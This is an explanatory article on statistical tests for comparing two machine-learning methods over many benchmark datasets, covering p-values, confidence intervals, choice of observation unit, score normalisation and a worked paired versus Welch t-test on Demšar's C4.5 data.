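# Testing whether one machine-learning method beats another across many benchmark datasets

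## What it means to compare two methods over many datasets

Researchers in machine learning judge a new method mostly by its scores on benchmark datasets, which are fixed collections of examples with known answers. "Method" can mean a model, a learning algorithm, a prompt or a training recipe. A high score on one dataset may reflect some peculiarity of that dataset, so researchers usually run the new method and an existing one, the baseline, on many datasets and compare their average scores. Many then apply a significance test, which calculates how likely luck alone would be to produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but it is harder to decide what kind of luck the test should account for.

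A typical results table has one row for each dataset, one column for each method and an average in the last row. The scores below are for two language models of a little over 0.8 billion parameters that Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained for *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which only some blocks of the network process each piece of text. In the baseline, a small central component called the router picks the blocks, while in the new design each block switches itself on or off. Scores are accuracies in per cent, plain or normalized, and the last column gives the difference *d* for each dataset, which is the new method's score minus the baseline's.

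| Benchmark | Baseline | New method | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 59.19 | 58.87 | −0.32 |
| HellaSwag | 29.37 | 28.27 | −1.10 |
| WinoGrande | 50.83 | 50.51 | −0.32 |
| ARC-Easy | 36.41 | 37.46 | +1.05 |
| ARC-Challenge | 23.29 | 21.67 | −1.62 |
| OpenBookQA | 25.00 | 26.60 | +1.60 |
| QQP | 37.57 | 39.93 | +2.36 |
| QNLI | 49.28 | 49.86 | +0.58 |
| SST-2 | 49.08 | 53.67 | +4.59 |
| **Average** | **40.00** | **40.76** | **+0.76** |

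The new design is 0.76 points ahead on average, but it loses on four of the nine benchmarks, and SST-2 alone accounts for 4.59 of the 6.82 points in the last column's total. SST-2 tests whether a sentence is positive or negative, so the baseline's score of 49.08 is no better than guessing. Without SST-2, the average gain falls to 0.28 points. Without SST-2 and QQP, the two models differ by at most 0.02 points on average.

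Chance can affect the results in such a table in several ways. For a single dataset, Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, listed four: the choice of test items, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm (a neural network starts from random weights) and errors in the test labels. A suite adds another, the choice of the datasets themselves. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, describes this using terms from experimental design. The methods are a fixed factor, because the researcher cares about these particular methods. The datasets are a random factor, because the researcher hopes to generalize to other datasets of the same kind. A claim that the new design is better in general, and not just on these nine benchmarks, therefore extends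 to datasets that were not tested.

### The vocabulary of a significance test

Every test starts from a **null hypothesis**, usually that there is no difference. For the table above, the null hypothesis might be that neither model has an advantage on benchmarks of this sort, so each is equally likely to do better on any one of them. If the benchmarks are also independent, the nine results behave like nine tosses of a fair coin.

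The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test held. The new model won five benchmarks to four. In nine tosses of a fair coin, one side must come up at least five times, so by this crude count the p-value is 1. If the model had won eight to one, the p-value would be 20/512, or 0.039, because 20 of the 512 equally likely sequences of nine wins and losses are at least that lopsided in one direction or the other.

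The **significance level** is a cut-off, by convention 0.05, and researchers call a difference "statistically significant" when the p-value falls below it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the analyst should fix the cut-off in advance as part of the design, whereas the p-value is unknown until the data are in. With nine datasets and a cut-off of 0.05, a split of eight to one is significant, but a split of seven to two, with a p-value of 0.18, is not.

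Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. A **Type I error** is declaring a difference when there is none, which happens under the eight-win rule in 3.9% of comparisons between equally good methods. A **Type II error** is missing a real difference. If the new method has an 80% chance of winning on any dataset of the relevant kind, which most people would call a clear advantage, it will win at least eight of nine only 44% of the time, and the test will miss the advantage the other 56%. The 44% is the test's **power** against an advantage of that size. With 18 datasets, the cut-off moves to 14 wins and the power rises to 72%.

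Counting wins ignores the sizes of the differences. To use them, we need to know how much their average could vary by chance, which the **standard error** measures. The nine differences in the table have a standard deviation of 1.92 points, and dividing by the square root of nine gives a standard error of 0.64. The average gain would shift by roughly that much if we drew another nine benchmarks from the same source. The observed average gain of 0.76 is only slightly larger than its standard error.

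A **confidence interval** turns the standard error into a range. For nine observations, the usual 95% interval reaches about 2.3 standard errors either side of the average, here from −0.7 to +2.2 points. Greenland and colleagues explain that one can read the interval as the set of true gains that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject, which here includes both zero and a gain of two points. The "95%" describes the procedure rather than any single interval. If the procedure's assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals that researchers compute this way will contain the true value.

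Liu and colleagues pooled results from three model sizes, which gave 27 pairs of scores. Their one-sided paired t-test (a test on the differences that counts only evidence in the new method's favour) gave a p-value of 0.037. The same test on the nine pairs above gives about 0.14. The published result therefore depends a good deal on whether one benchmark scored at three model sizes counts as three observations or one.

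### What a p-value does not tell you

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean the null hypothesis has a 4% chance of being true. Reading it that way is the most common mistake. Suppose we run 1,000 comparisons on nine datasets each, 900 of them between equally good methods and 100 in which the new method has the 80% advantage described above. About 35 of the 900 and 44 of the 100 would be significant under the eight-win rule. All of these results have p-values below 0.05, but nearly half are false positives. That share depends on how many of the new methods were better to begin with, which the p-value doesn't measure.

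A similar mistake is to call the p-value the probability that chance produced the result. Greenland and colleagues call this "just as false", but it still appears in machine-learning papers with correct formulas. *MacrOData* (2026), which introduces a large benchmark suite for detecting outliers in tabular data, defines its p-value correctly but then describes it as "the probability that model A outperforms model B by chance".

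A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a gain. A test that counts wins gives the same p-value, 0.004, to a method that wins by a hundredth of a point on all nine datasets and to one that wins by ten points on all nine. Drummond argues in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that with enough data some difference, however small, will nearly always reach significance, and he urges researchers to publish confidence intervals so that readers can see its size. A large p-value, in turn, doesn't prove that two methods are equal. For example, the interval in the table above includes zero and extends to +2.2 points, so the data are consistent with no gain and with a gain nearly three times the observed one.

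People also mistake one minus the p-value for the chance that a significant result will repeat. In the example with the 80% advantage, a significant result has a 44% chance of being significant again on nine new datasets, whatever its first p-value was.

Finally, a small p-value is evidence against all of the test's assumptions taken together. One of these, as Greenland and colleagues point out, is that nobody chose which analysis to present based on the results. A researcher who tries five benchmark suites and publishes the one with the smallest p-value has broken that assumption, so the p-value may be small because of the selection rather than because the methods differ.

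People have long misread p-values, and teaching has not solved the problem. In March 2016, the American Statistical Association issued six principles on p-values, listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). The first is that p-values can indicate "how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model". The second is that they do not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the same misreadings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. Confidence intervals reduced some of the errors, but error rates stayed high.

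### From one dataset to many

Statistical work on comparing learning algorithms began with two classifiers (programs that sort examples into classes) on a single dataset. Dietterich's 1998 paper listed nine questions a researcher might ask and focused on which of two learning algorithms will produce the more accurate classifiers, given one small dataset. He considered five statistical tests for answering it. To measure their Type I error, he simulated two algorithms with the same overall error rate, one weaker on the first half of the population and the other weaker on the second half, so any difference a test detected between them was a false alarm.

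Two popular tests failed badly enough that Dietterich said researchers should never use them. One compared two error proportions as if they came from separate test sets. The other split the data at random several times, trained and tested both algorithms on each split, and ran a paired t-test on the differences. Because the splits share most of their data, the differences are not independent, and the test underestimates how much they could vary. A t-test over the parts of a tenfold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, had a milder form of the same problem. For algorithms that take too long to run more than once, Dietterich recommended McNemar's test, which uses only the test items that exactly one of the two classifiers gets wrong. For faster algorithms, he proposed a new test built on five rounds of twofold cross-validation.

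Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, corrected the random-splits test. The ordinary version estimates the variance of the average difference by dividing the variance of the individual differences by the number of splits, *J*. Nadeau and Bengio instead multiplied the variance of the individual differences by 1/*J* + *n*₂/*n*₁, where *n*₂ is the size of each test set and *n*₁ the size of each training set. With 15 splits and training sets five times as large as the test sets, the correction doubles the standard error. More splits shrink the first term but not the second, so the standard error cannot approach zero, and resampling the same data cannot make an arbitrarily small difference significant.

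Everything so far concerned one dataset at a time. The last of Dietterich's nine questions was which of two algorithms, given data from several domains, will do better on new ones. He called it "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning" and left it to future research. Some researchers were already answering it with simple tests on one score per dataset, but he objected that these tests ignored the uncertainty in each score.

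Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, treated the datasets as the sample. Repeated training and testing within a dataset then serves only to produce a reliable score for that dataset, and the test relies on the variation between datasets. Because the test never uses the spread across splits, overlap between training sets, a major problem in Dietterich's simulations, no longer inflates the Type I error. Demšar therefore considered comparing over many datasets simpler than comparing on one. However, the sample is small. *N*, the number of datasets, may be as low as five and is usually well below 30, however many thousands of test items each dataset holds. Demšar worked through the candidate tests on fourteen datasets and recommended rank-based ones, Wilcoxon's for two methods and Friedman's for more.

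He also reviewed five years of proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to see what researchers did in practice. Of the 491 papers, he picked out the 174 that compared at least two classifiers by some performance score.

| Year | Papers | Relevant papers | With any overall comparison | With averages over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 54 | 19 | 53% | 0% |
| 2000 | 152 | 45 | 44% | 4% |
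| 2001 | 80 | 25 | 44% | 6% |
| 2002 | 87 | 31 | 26% | 0% |
| 2003 | 118 | 54 | 45% | 10% |

About 42% of the relevant papers used some procedure to compare the methods over the whole suite. The rest left readers to judge from the table of scores, perhaps with an informal remark. Almost all the significance tests were t-tests between pairs of methods, and some papers then counted the significant wins and losses. Only a few papers a year applied the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter significance threshold when a researcher runs many tests. Demšar warned that the figures were rough because some papers did not describe their procedures clearly.

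About one in twenty of the relevant papers Demšar surveyed averaged scores over datasets, and he inferred that the community found such averages meaningless. That share looks odd today, when Liu and colleagues, for example, base their claim of better benchmark performance on an average. Testing practice has not settled either. Williams reports that only one of five papers he reviewed for a recent leading conference compared its models satisfactorily.

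The tests now vary widely. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) applies one-sided Welch's t-tests to the five folds of a cross-validation, treating the two sets of scores as independent samples, and does not correct for multiple tests. *MacrOData* randomly flips the signs of the per-dataset differences and checks how often their total is as large as the observed total. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), a study of language models on tabular data, follows Demšar in taking the dataset as the unit of analysis and runs a one-sided Wilcoxon test against random guessing over 24 datasets.

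## Choosing what counts as one observation, and a common scale

A researcher comparing two methods can ask whether the new one is better on the datasets tested, or whether it is better on similar datasets, including untested ones. The choice determines what counts as one observation. If the claim covers only the tested datasets, a repeat of the study would use the same datasets, and only the test items, training runs and other sources of variation within each dataset would change. The observations are then items or runs, and there may be thousands. If the claim extends to similar datasets, the tested datasets are a sample, each contributes one difference in score between the methods, and the sample size is the number of datasets, *N*.

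A small model makes the distinction exact. We can write the difference on dataset *i* as

*d*ᵢ = δ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

where δ is the average true gain over all datasets of the relevant kind, *u*ᵢ is the amount by which the true gain on dataset *i* departs from that average, and *e*ᵢ is the noise from a limited number of items and runs. Let *u*ᵢ have variance τ² and *e*ᵢ variance σ², and let all of them be independent. As an estimate of the true gain on these *N* datasets, the average difference has variance σ²/*N*. As an estimate of δ, it has variance (τ² + σ²)/*N*. More test items and more training runs shrink σ², so the uncertainty about a fixed suite can get as close to zero as the budget allows. They do nothing to τ², and only more datasets reduce that part.

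The spread of the observed differences already includes both τ² and σ², so a test on the *N* differences doesn't need a separate error estimate for each score. This largely answers Dietterich's complaint that such tests ignored the uncertainty in the scores.

The same choice comes up within a single benchmark, whose questions can be treated as the whole target or as a sample of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in *New Report* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the benchmark's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of questions, and some pairs of language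 models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Neither choice is wrong, but the narrow claim is easier to establish. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade learners' writing, calculates a generalizability coefficient, a measure of reliability from 0 to 1, for both kinds of claim. From the same data, the coefficient is 0.93 when the three grading models stand for language models in general and 0.98 when the claim covers only those three. The tutorial advises stating which claim the coefficient supports.

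"Datasets like these" also needs a definition, because benchmark datasets aren't a random sample. *Beyond IID* (2026), a large comparison of methods for tabular data, collected 1,128 datasets and kept 142. Among other criteria, each had to have at least 100 training examples and a task that a practitioner would want to solve. A significant result there applies, at best, to datasets that would pass the same filter. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tabular benchmarks often used one name for datasets with different preprocessing, features or even targets. A researcher who copies the baseline's scores from another paper may therefore be comparing scores on two different problems.

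### Where the variation inside a dataset comes from

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of noise changes a score. They used five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks with BERT (an early language model) and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of noise in training, they trained the model 200 times, changing only that source. To vary the data, they drew a new training set at random, with replacement, and tested on the examples left over.

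Redrawing the data changed the scores most. The random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about as much as the order of the training examples. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the whole process of tuning hyperparameters (settings such as learning rate, chosen before the final training run) 20 times for each of three popular search methods. On average, the choice of settings added as much variance as the starting weights. These contributions overlap, so they cannot simply be added up.

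Much of the variance from redrawing the data comes from small test sets. If a classifier has true accuracy *p*, its measured accuracy on *n* independent items has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 1.3 points for 90% accuracy on 500 items. This formula came close to the spread that Bouthillier and colleagues observed on the three classification tasks. The overall noise was about as large as the typical published improvement over the previous best result.

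Researchers commonly train a model a few times with different starting weights and average the results. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this with an ideal procedure that varies everything, including the hyperparameter search. On the task where the common practice worked best, averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in starting weights was no more precise than averaging two ideal runs. When the runs varied everything except the search, their average was as precise as that of 2 to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred ideal runs.

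*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) explains why repeated training helps so little. It divides the noise in measuring a trained model into a shared part, which comes from which items happen to be in the test set, and a part specific to each training run. Retraining on a fixed split divides the run-specific part by the number of runs but does not reduce the shared part, so it doesn't help at all if the algorithm has no randomness. The remedy is to redraw the split repeatedly. On real image and text data, 20 random splits reduced the noise by as much as a test set up to about 11 times larger would have. The gain was still growing after five splits, where a common rule of thumb suggests stopping.

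The order of importance that Bouthillier and colleagues found need not hold in every setting. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned a language model several times on the same text, changing only the seed that set the starting weights of the trainable part and the order of the data. They scored every version on the same 1,000 items. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error expected for a benchmark of that size. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Bouthillier and colleagues changed the training data and the test items together. But the 2026 result shows that an error bar computed from the number of test items can miss most of the noise.

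For a suite, all of this is part of σ², and repetition is most useful where the datasets are small. So Erickson and colleagues run ten rounds of threefold cross-validation on datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples and three rounds on larger ones. But repetition does not add observations. Five folds on each of fourteen datasets do not give 70 independent results, and Demšar knew of no test that could account for the overlap between the folds' training sets.

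### A gain tested on 12,590 queries

Bouthillier and colleagues point out that when trained models can't be retrained, the test data are the only remaining source of variation. Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026) were in that position in *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*. An embedding model turns a query or a document page into a list of numbers, and a search engine returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Zhang and colleagues added a second comparison, between individual pieces of the query and the page, without any new training. They scored the result on 24 tasks of finding visual documents, such as scanned reports, using a measure from 0 to 100 of how well the system orders its top five results.

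For the larger of their two main models, Zhang and colleagues reported an average gain of 0.48 points. They pooled 12,590 queries from the 24 tasks and ran a paired t-test on the per-query differences, which gave a t-statistic of 5.09 and a p-value below 0.0001. Their 95% interval for the gain, 0.25 to 0.56, is well above zero, but it is centred on 0.40. The t-statistic also fits a gain of 0.40 better than one of 0.48, so one of the published figures is probably slightly off.

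This result answers the fixed-suite question. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model's weights and the scoring procedure never change, so they can test whether the gain is large relative to the variation from the choice of queries. The gain is large by that measure, so the method would almost certainly come out ahead again on new queries for the same 24 tasks. The p-value is not evidence about a twenty-fifth task, because the test does not use the variation between tasks.

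The published averages suggest that the gain varies. It averaged 0.63 points over one group of ten tasks, 1.22 over a group of four and 0.34 over a group of six. Over the last four tasks, labelled "OOD" (out of distribution), the model lost an average of 0.06 points.

How much this matters depends on τ, the standard deviation of the true gain from task to task. With tasks weighted equally, the average gain was 0.55 points, and query noise gave it a standard error of about 0.08. If τ were 0.5 points, the standard error for tasks of this kind would be about 0.13, and the gain would be more than four times that. If τ were 1.5 points, the standard error would be about 0.32 and the gain only 1.7 times that, short of the 2.07 that a two-sided t-test on 24 observations requires at the 0.05 level. Ten times as many queries would hardly change the result for τ = 1.5.

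The choice of tasks also determines where a result applies. Zhang and colleagues tested on retrieval tasks because they expected matching small details to help there but not in classification. On ten image-classification tasks, their smaller model lost 0.28 points. As they acknowledge, their results therefore apply to fine-grained retrieval.

### Putting different datasets on one scale

Treating each dataset as one observation means averaging differences across datasets, which doesn't obviously make sense. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy removes half of the remaining errors, while going from 60% to 61% removes one in forty, yet both count as one point. Demšar quotes Geoffrey Webb's 2000 objection that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable". If they are not, the average score is meaningless, and so is the average difference, because it equals the difference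 between the two methods' averages. Demšar made an exception for suites of related problems, such as databases on one disease from several hospitals.

His own comparison of two versions of C4.5 shows why the choice matters. C4.5 is a program that learns decision trees, which classify an example through a series of tests on its features. The baseline sets no minimum number of training examples at the end of each branch. The new method, C4.5+m, chooses a minimum by cross-validation within the training data. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last three columns express the difference *d* on other scales.

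| Dataset | C4.5 | C4.5+m | *d* | *d* as % of average score | % of error removed | *d* as share of best-to-worst range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 | +0.65 | +2.1 | +0.14 |
| Breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 | −1.34 | −2.0 | −0.27 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 | +1.77 | +37.0 | +1.00 |
| Cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 | +5.12 | +8.9 | +1.00 |
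| Ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 | +0.68 | +5.1 | +0.38 |
| Iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 | −0.54 | −7.8 | −0.25 |
| Liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 | +1.05 | +2.1 | +0.09 |
| Lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 | +7.81 | +28.0 | +0.63 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 | undefined | undefined |
| Primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 | +2.31 | +36.7 | +0.88 |
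| Rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 | +7.32 | +12.3 | +0.85 |
| Voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 | +0.92 | +32.1 | +1.00 |
| Wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 | +2.17 | +48.8 | +0.66 |
| **Average** | **0.805** | **0.820** | **+0.0155** | **+1.99** | **+15.6** | **+0.47** |

**Relative differences.** The simplest correction Demšar mentions is to divide each difference by the average of the two scores, so the same gain counts for more where both methods score low. Here all the scores lie between 0.58 and 1, so the correction changes little, and lymphography still has the largest gain.

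The ranking of datasets depends on whether we count successes or failures. If we define the error as one minus the AUC and measure the share of it that the new method removes, wine comes first with 49% and lymphography falls to fifth. This scale gives much more weight than raw differences do to improvements on a baseline that was already good. However, it is unstable when the baseline error is near zero. On voting, a gain of 0.009 counts as a 32% reduction, and on mushroom, where both methods are perfect, the ratio is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

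Averaging plain ratios of two methods' errors can make each method look worse than the other. If the new method's error is twice the baseline's on one dataset and half of it on another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average to 1.25, and swapping the methods also gives 1.25. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this, because log 2 and log 0.5 cancel. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the ratios, which Webb used. Demšar doubted that it helped much, because the result is still an ordinary average, only of logarithms. In his example, the log ratio of the two AUCs is within 0.01 percentage points of the relative difference on every dataset.

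**Normalised scores.** A third approach puts every dataset on a range from 0 to 1 by computing (score − low)/(high − low). Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, discuss how to choose the two ends. The score from random guessing is a natural low, but a sensible high is harder to find. Fixed ends like these help when guessing earns 50% on one benchmark and 25% on another. In Demšar's example, guessing earns an AUC of 0.5 on every dataset, so with a high of 1 the formula would double each difference and change nothing of substance.

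Many researchers instead use the best and worst scores in the table as the two ends of the scale, which makes the result depend on the other methods in the table. With only C4.5 and C4.5+m, the winner always gets 1 and the loser 0, so normalising discards the margins and leaves only a count of wins. The last column above uses the range over four methods, because Demšar also tested two variants that tune a second setting. Adding those variants cuts the gain on the adult dataset from 1 to 0.14, although the raw scores of C4.5 and C4.5+m are unchanged. Voting, with a raw gain of 0.009, now counts for more than lymphography, with 0.063, because the four methods have similar scores on voting.

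A similar measure in *Beyond IID*, called Improvability, expresses each method's error relative to that of the best method. It reflects the size of the gaps between methods, but adding a new best method changes every method's score.

**Ranks** record only the order of the methods on each dataset, so using them doesn't require assuming that a point on one dataset means the same as a point on another. Erickson and colleagues use a related measure, Elo ratings, for their leaderboard. Elo turns pairwise wins and losses into a rating, where a gap of 400 points corresponds to an expected ten wins for every loss. Longjohn and colleagues note that ranks discard the size of the difference between methods.

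That loss can reverse a conclusion. In one of Eve and colleagues' experiments, two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, learned to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. BERT had the slightly higher average score, but XLM-RoBERTa won on roughly 70% to 85% of single splits. XLM-RoBERTa was usually a little better but occasionally failed to learn anything useful. A researcher who can retrain after a failure may prefer XLM-RoBERTa, while one who can train only once may prefer BERT.

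Wilcoxon's test, which Demšar recommended, ranks the differences across datasets by absolute size, so a larger gain counts for more, but only according to its rank.

No scale is correct for every purpose, and *Beyond IID* lets researchers report whichever measure best fits their question. This is safe only if they choose the measure before seeing the results.

### How much weight each dataset gets

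An average over datasets weights them all equally, but the datasets with the largest differences influence it most. The fourteen differences in Demšar's example sum to 0.217, and lymphography alone accounts for 0.063, or 29%. Lymphography, rheum and cmc together account for about two thirds. Without lymphography, the average gain falls from 0.0155 to 0.0118. In the ranks that Wilcoxon's test uses, lymphography gets 14 of the 105 points, or 13%, and in a count of wins it is one dataset in fourteen. Demšar objected to averages because excellent performance on one dataset can make up for poor performance on the others. He allowed that a researcher may sometimes want this, but thought most would prefer a method that does well on as many problems as possible.

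The alternative to equal weight per dataset is equal weight per test item, which is what happens when a researcher pools all the items. An example from Longjohn and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. Two models answer questions on three tasks:

| | Task 1 (200 items) | Task 2 (10,000 items) | Task 3 (20,000 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Model B, correct | 115 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

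Model B is 7.5 points ahead on the smallest task and tied on the others. It leads by 2.5 points if each task has equal weight, but by 0.05 points (15 questions in 30,200) if each question does.

Weighting tasks equally also lets the noisiest score dominate. If the two models' errors are independent, about 97% of the variance of the 2.5-point lead comes from the 200-item task. Longjohn and colleagues resampled the items and got a 95% interval from about 1 point in Model A's favour to 5.9 points in Model B's. They had set the true advantage on the small task at 2.5 points, so the true average advantage was 0.8 points, a third of the observed lead.

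Weighting every item equally suits a claim about the pooled questions, for instance when their mix matches what a product's users will ask. It rarely suits a claim about new datasets, because a benchmark's size usually reflects how easy its items were to collect. When datasets are the sample, the natural starting point is to compute one difference per dataset and weight these differences equally, although a mixed model, which estimates τ² and σ² separately, can give less weight to noisy scores.

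In Zhang and colleagues' study, the two weightings gave fairly similar results, 0.48 points when weighted by query and 0.55 when weighted by task. The results differ more when a method helps mainly on small datasets or mainly on large ones.

Even when every dataset has equal weight, the overall average depends on how many datasets of each kind the suite contains. *Beyond IID* lists as a limitation that some kinds of data have more datasets than others and that the kinds overlap, so its overall leaderboard over-represents some kinds and under-represents others. A method that is good at the most common kind can lead the average even if it loses on every other kind. Reporting an average for each kind of data next to the overall one lets readers see when this has happened.

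## The paired t-test and Welch's t-test worked on the same fourteen datasets

Tuning raised C4.5's average AUC by 0.0155 over Demšar's fourteen datasets. A t-test divides this gain by its standard error to get *t*. The paired t-test and Welch's t-test use the same average gain but calculate the standard error differently. The one-sided p-value is about 0.007 with the paired test and about 0.40 with Welch's.

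### The two formulas

Let *A*ᵢ be the baseline's score on dataset *i*, *B*ᵢ the new method's score, and *d*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ. The paired t-test uses only the differences:

*t* = *d̄* / (*s* / √*N*)

Here *d̄* is the average of the *N* differences and *s* is their standard deviation. To get *s*, we subtract *d̄* from each difference, square the results, add them up, divide by *N* − 1 and take the square root. The denominator, *s*/√*N*, is the standard error.

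If the true average gain is zero, *t* follows Student's t-distribution across samples of datasets. This distribution is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. Its shape depends on the **degrees of freedom**, the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate of *s*. This is *N* − 1 here, because *d̄* and all but one of the differences determine the last. Soch (2021), in *Proof*, derives the result for differences that are independent draws from one normal distribution. The scores themselves can be skewed as long as their differences meet this condition. Whether the fourteen differences look normal has to be checked separately.

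Demšar writes *t* as the average difference divided by σ with a subscript *d*, which is the standard error of that average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the differences would give a *t* of 0.76 on his data instead of 2.85.

Welch's t-test treats the two columns of scores as separate samples:

*t* = (*B̄* − *Ā*) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

*Ā* and *B̄* are the averages of the two columns, *s*₁ and *s*₂ their standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the number of scores in each. The degrees of freedom, ν, come from an approximation that *Computational Methods*, a page of documentation for the statistics program SAS, credits to Satterthwaite (1946). Writing *v*₁ for *s*₁²/*n*₁ and *v*₂ for *s*₂²/*n*₂:

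ν = (*v*₁ + *v*₂)² / (*v*₁²/(*n*₁ − 1) + *v*₂²/(*n*₂ − 1))

The result is usually not a whole number. It is largest, at *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2, when both columns have the same variance and length. When nearly all the variance comes from one column, ν falls to about that column's size minus one. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of neurons in medical language models, has an extreme case in which two samples of 500 results have standard deviations of 0.1994 and 0.0021. Here ν is 499, out of a possible 998.

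That study used Welch's test because Student's unpaired test assumes equal variances and would be, in the paper's words, "badly anti-conservative", meaning too quick to declare a difference. That is a real risk when the samples differ in size. But with equal sizes, both tests give the same *t* and differ only in their degrees of freedom, and the p-value hardly changes between 499 and 998 degrees of freedom. Two methods scored on the same suite always have the same number of scores, so what follows about Welch's test also holds for Student's unpaired test.

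The standard error formula in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* mistakenly divides both variances by *n*₁. This made no difference there because both samples had five scores, but it would matter for samples of different sizes.

### The paired test, step by step

The table repeats Demšar's scores and adds two columns for the calculation. The last column is in millionths.

| Dataset | C4.5 (*A*) | C4.5+m (*B*) | *d* | *d* − 0.0155 | Squared (×10⁻⁶) |
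|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 | −0.0105 | 110.25 |
| Breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 | −0.0235 | 552.25 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 | +0.0015 | 2.25 |
| Cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 | +0.0175 | 306.25 |
| Ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 | −0.0095 | 90.25 |
| Iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 | −0.0205 | 420.25 |
| Liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 | −0.0085 | 72.25 |
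| Lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.000 | −0.0155 | 240.25 |
| Lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 | +0.0475 | 2,256.25 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.0155 | 240.25 |
| Primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 | +0.0065 | 42.25 |
| Rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 | +0.0315 | 992.25 |
| Voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 | −0.0065 | 42.25 |
| Wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 | +0.0055 | 30.25 |
| **Total** | **11.269** | **11.486** | **+0.217** | **0** | **5,397.5** |

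The differences add up to 0.217, so their mean is 0.0155. The squared deviations from that mean add up to 0.0053975, and dividing by 13 gives a variance of 0.000415. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.0204, and dividing it by √14 gives a standard error of 0.00545. So *t* is 0.0155/0.00545, or 2.85.

With 13 degrees of freedom and no true gain, *t* exceeds 1.77 in 5% of samples and 2.85 in about 0.7%, so the p-value is about 0.007 one-sided and 0.014 two-sided. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.16 standard errors either side of the average gain, from 0.004 to 0.027. The data are therefore consistent with a true gain as small as a quarter of the observed one or nearly twice as large.

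Because the spread of the differences is in the denominator of *t*, a larger gain on one dataset can weaken the evidence that the new method is better. Suppose C4.5+m had gained 0.126 on lymphography instead of 0.063, with everything else the same. The average gain would rise from 0.0155 to 0.020, but the standard deviation would rise from 0.020 to 0.034, and *t* would fall from 2.85 to 2.20. Demšar lists this among the t-test's weaknesses, because outliers inflate the standard error and reduce the test's power.

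The test uses the average difference, so it also depends on the scale, but the scale matters little here. *t* is 2.65 when each difference is expressed as a percentage of the average score, and 3.06 when each is expressed as a share of the baseline's error, with the mushroom dataset left out. The one-sided p-values are about 0.010 and 0.005.

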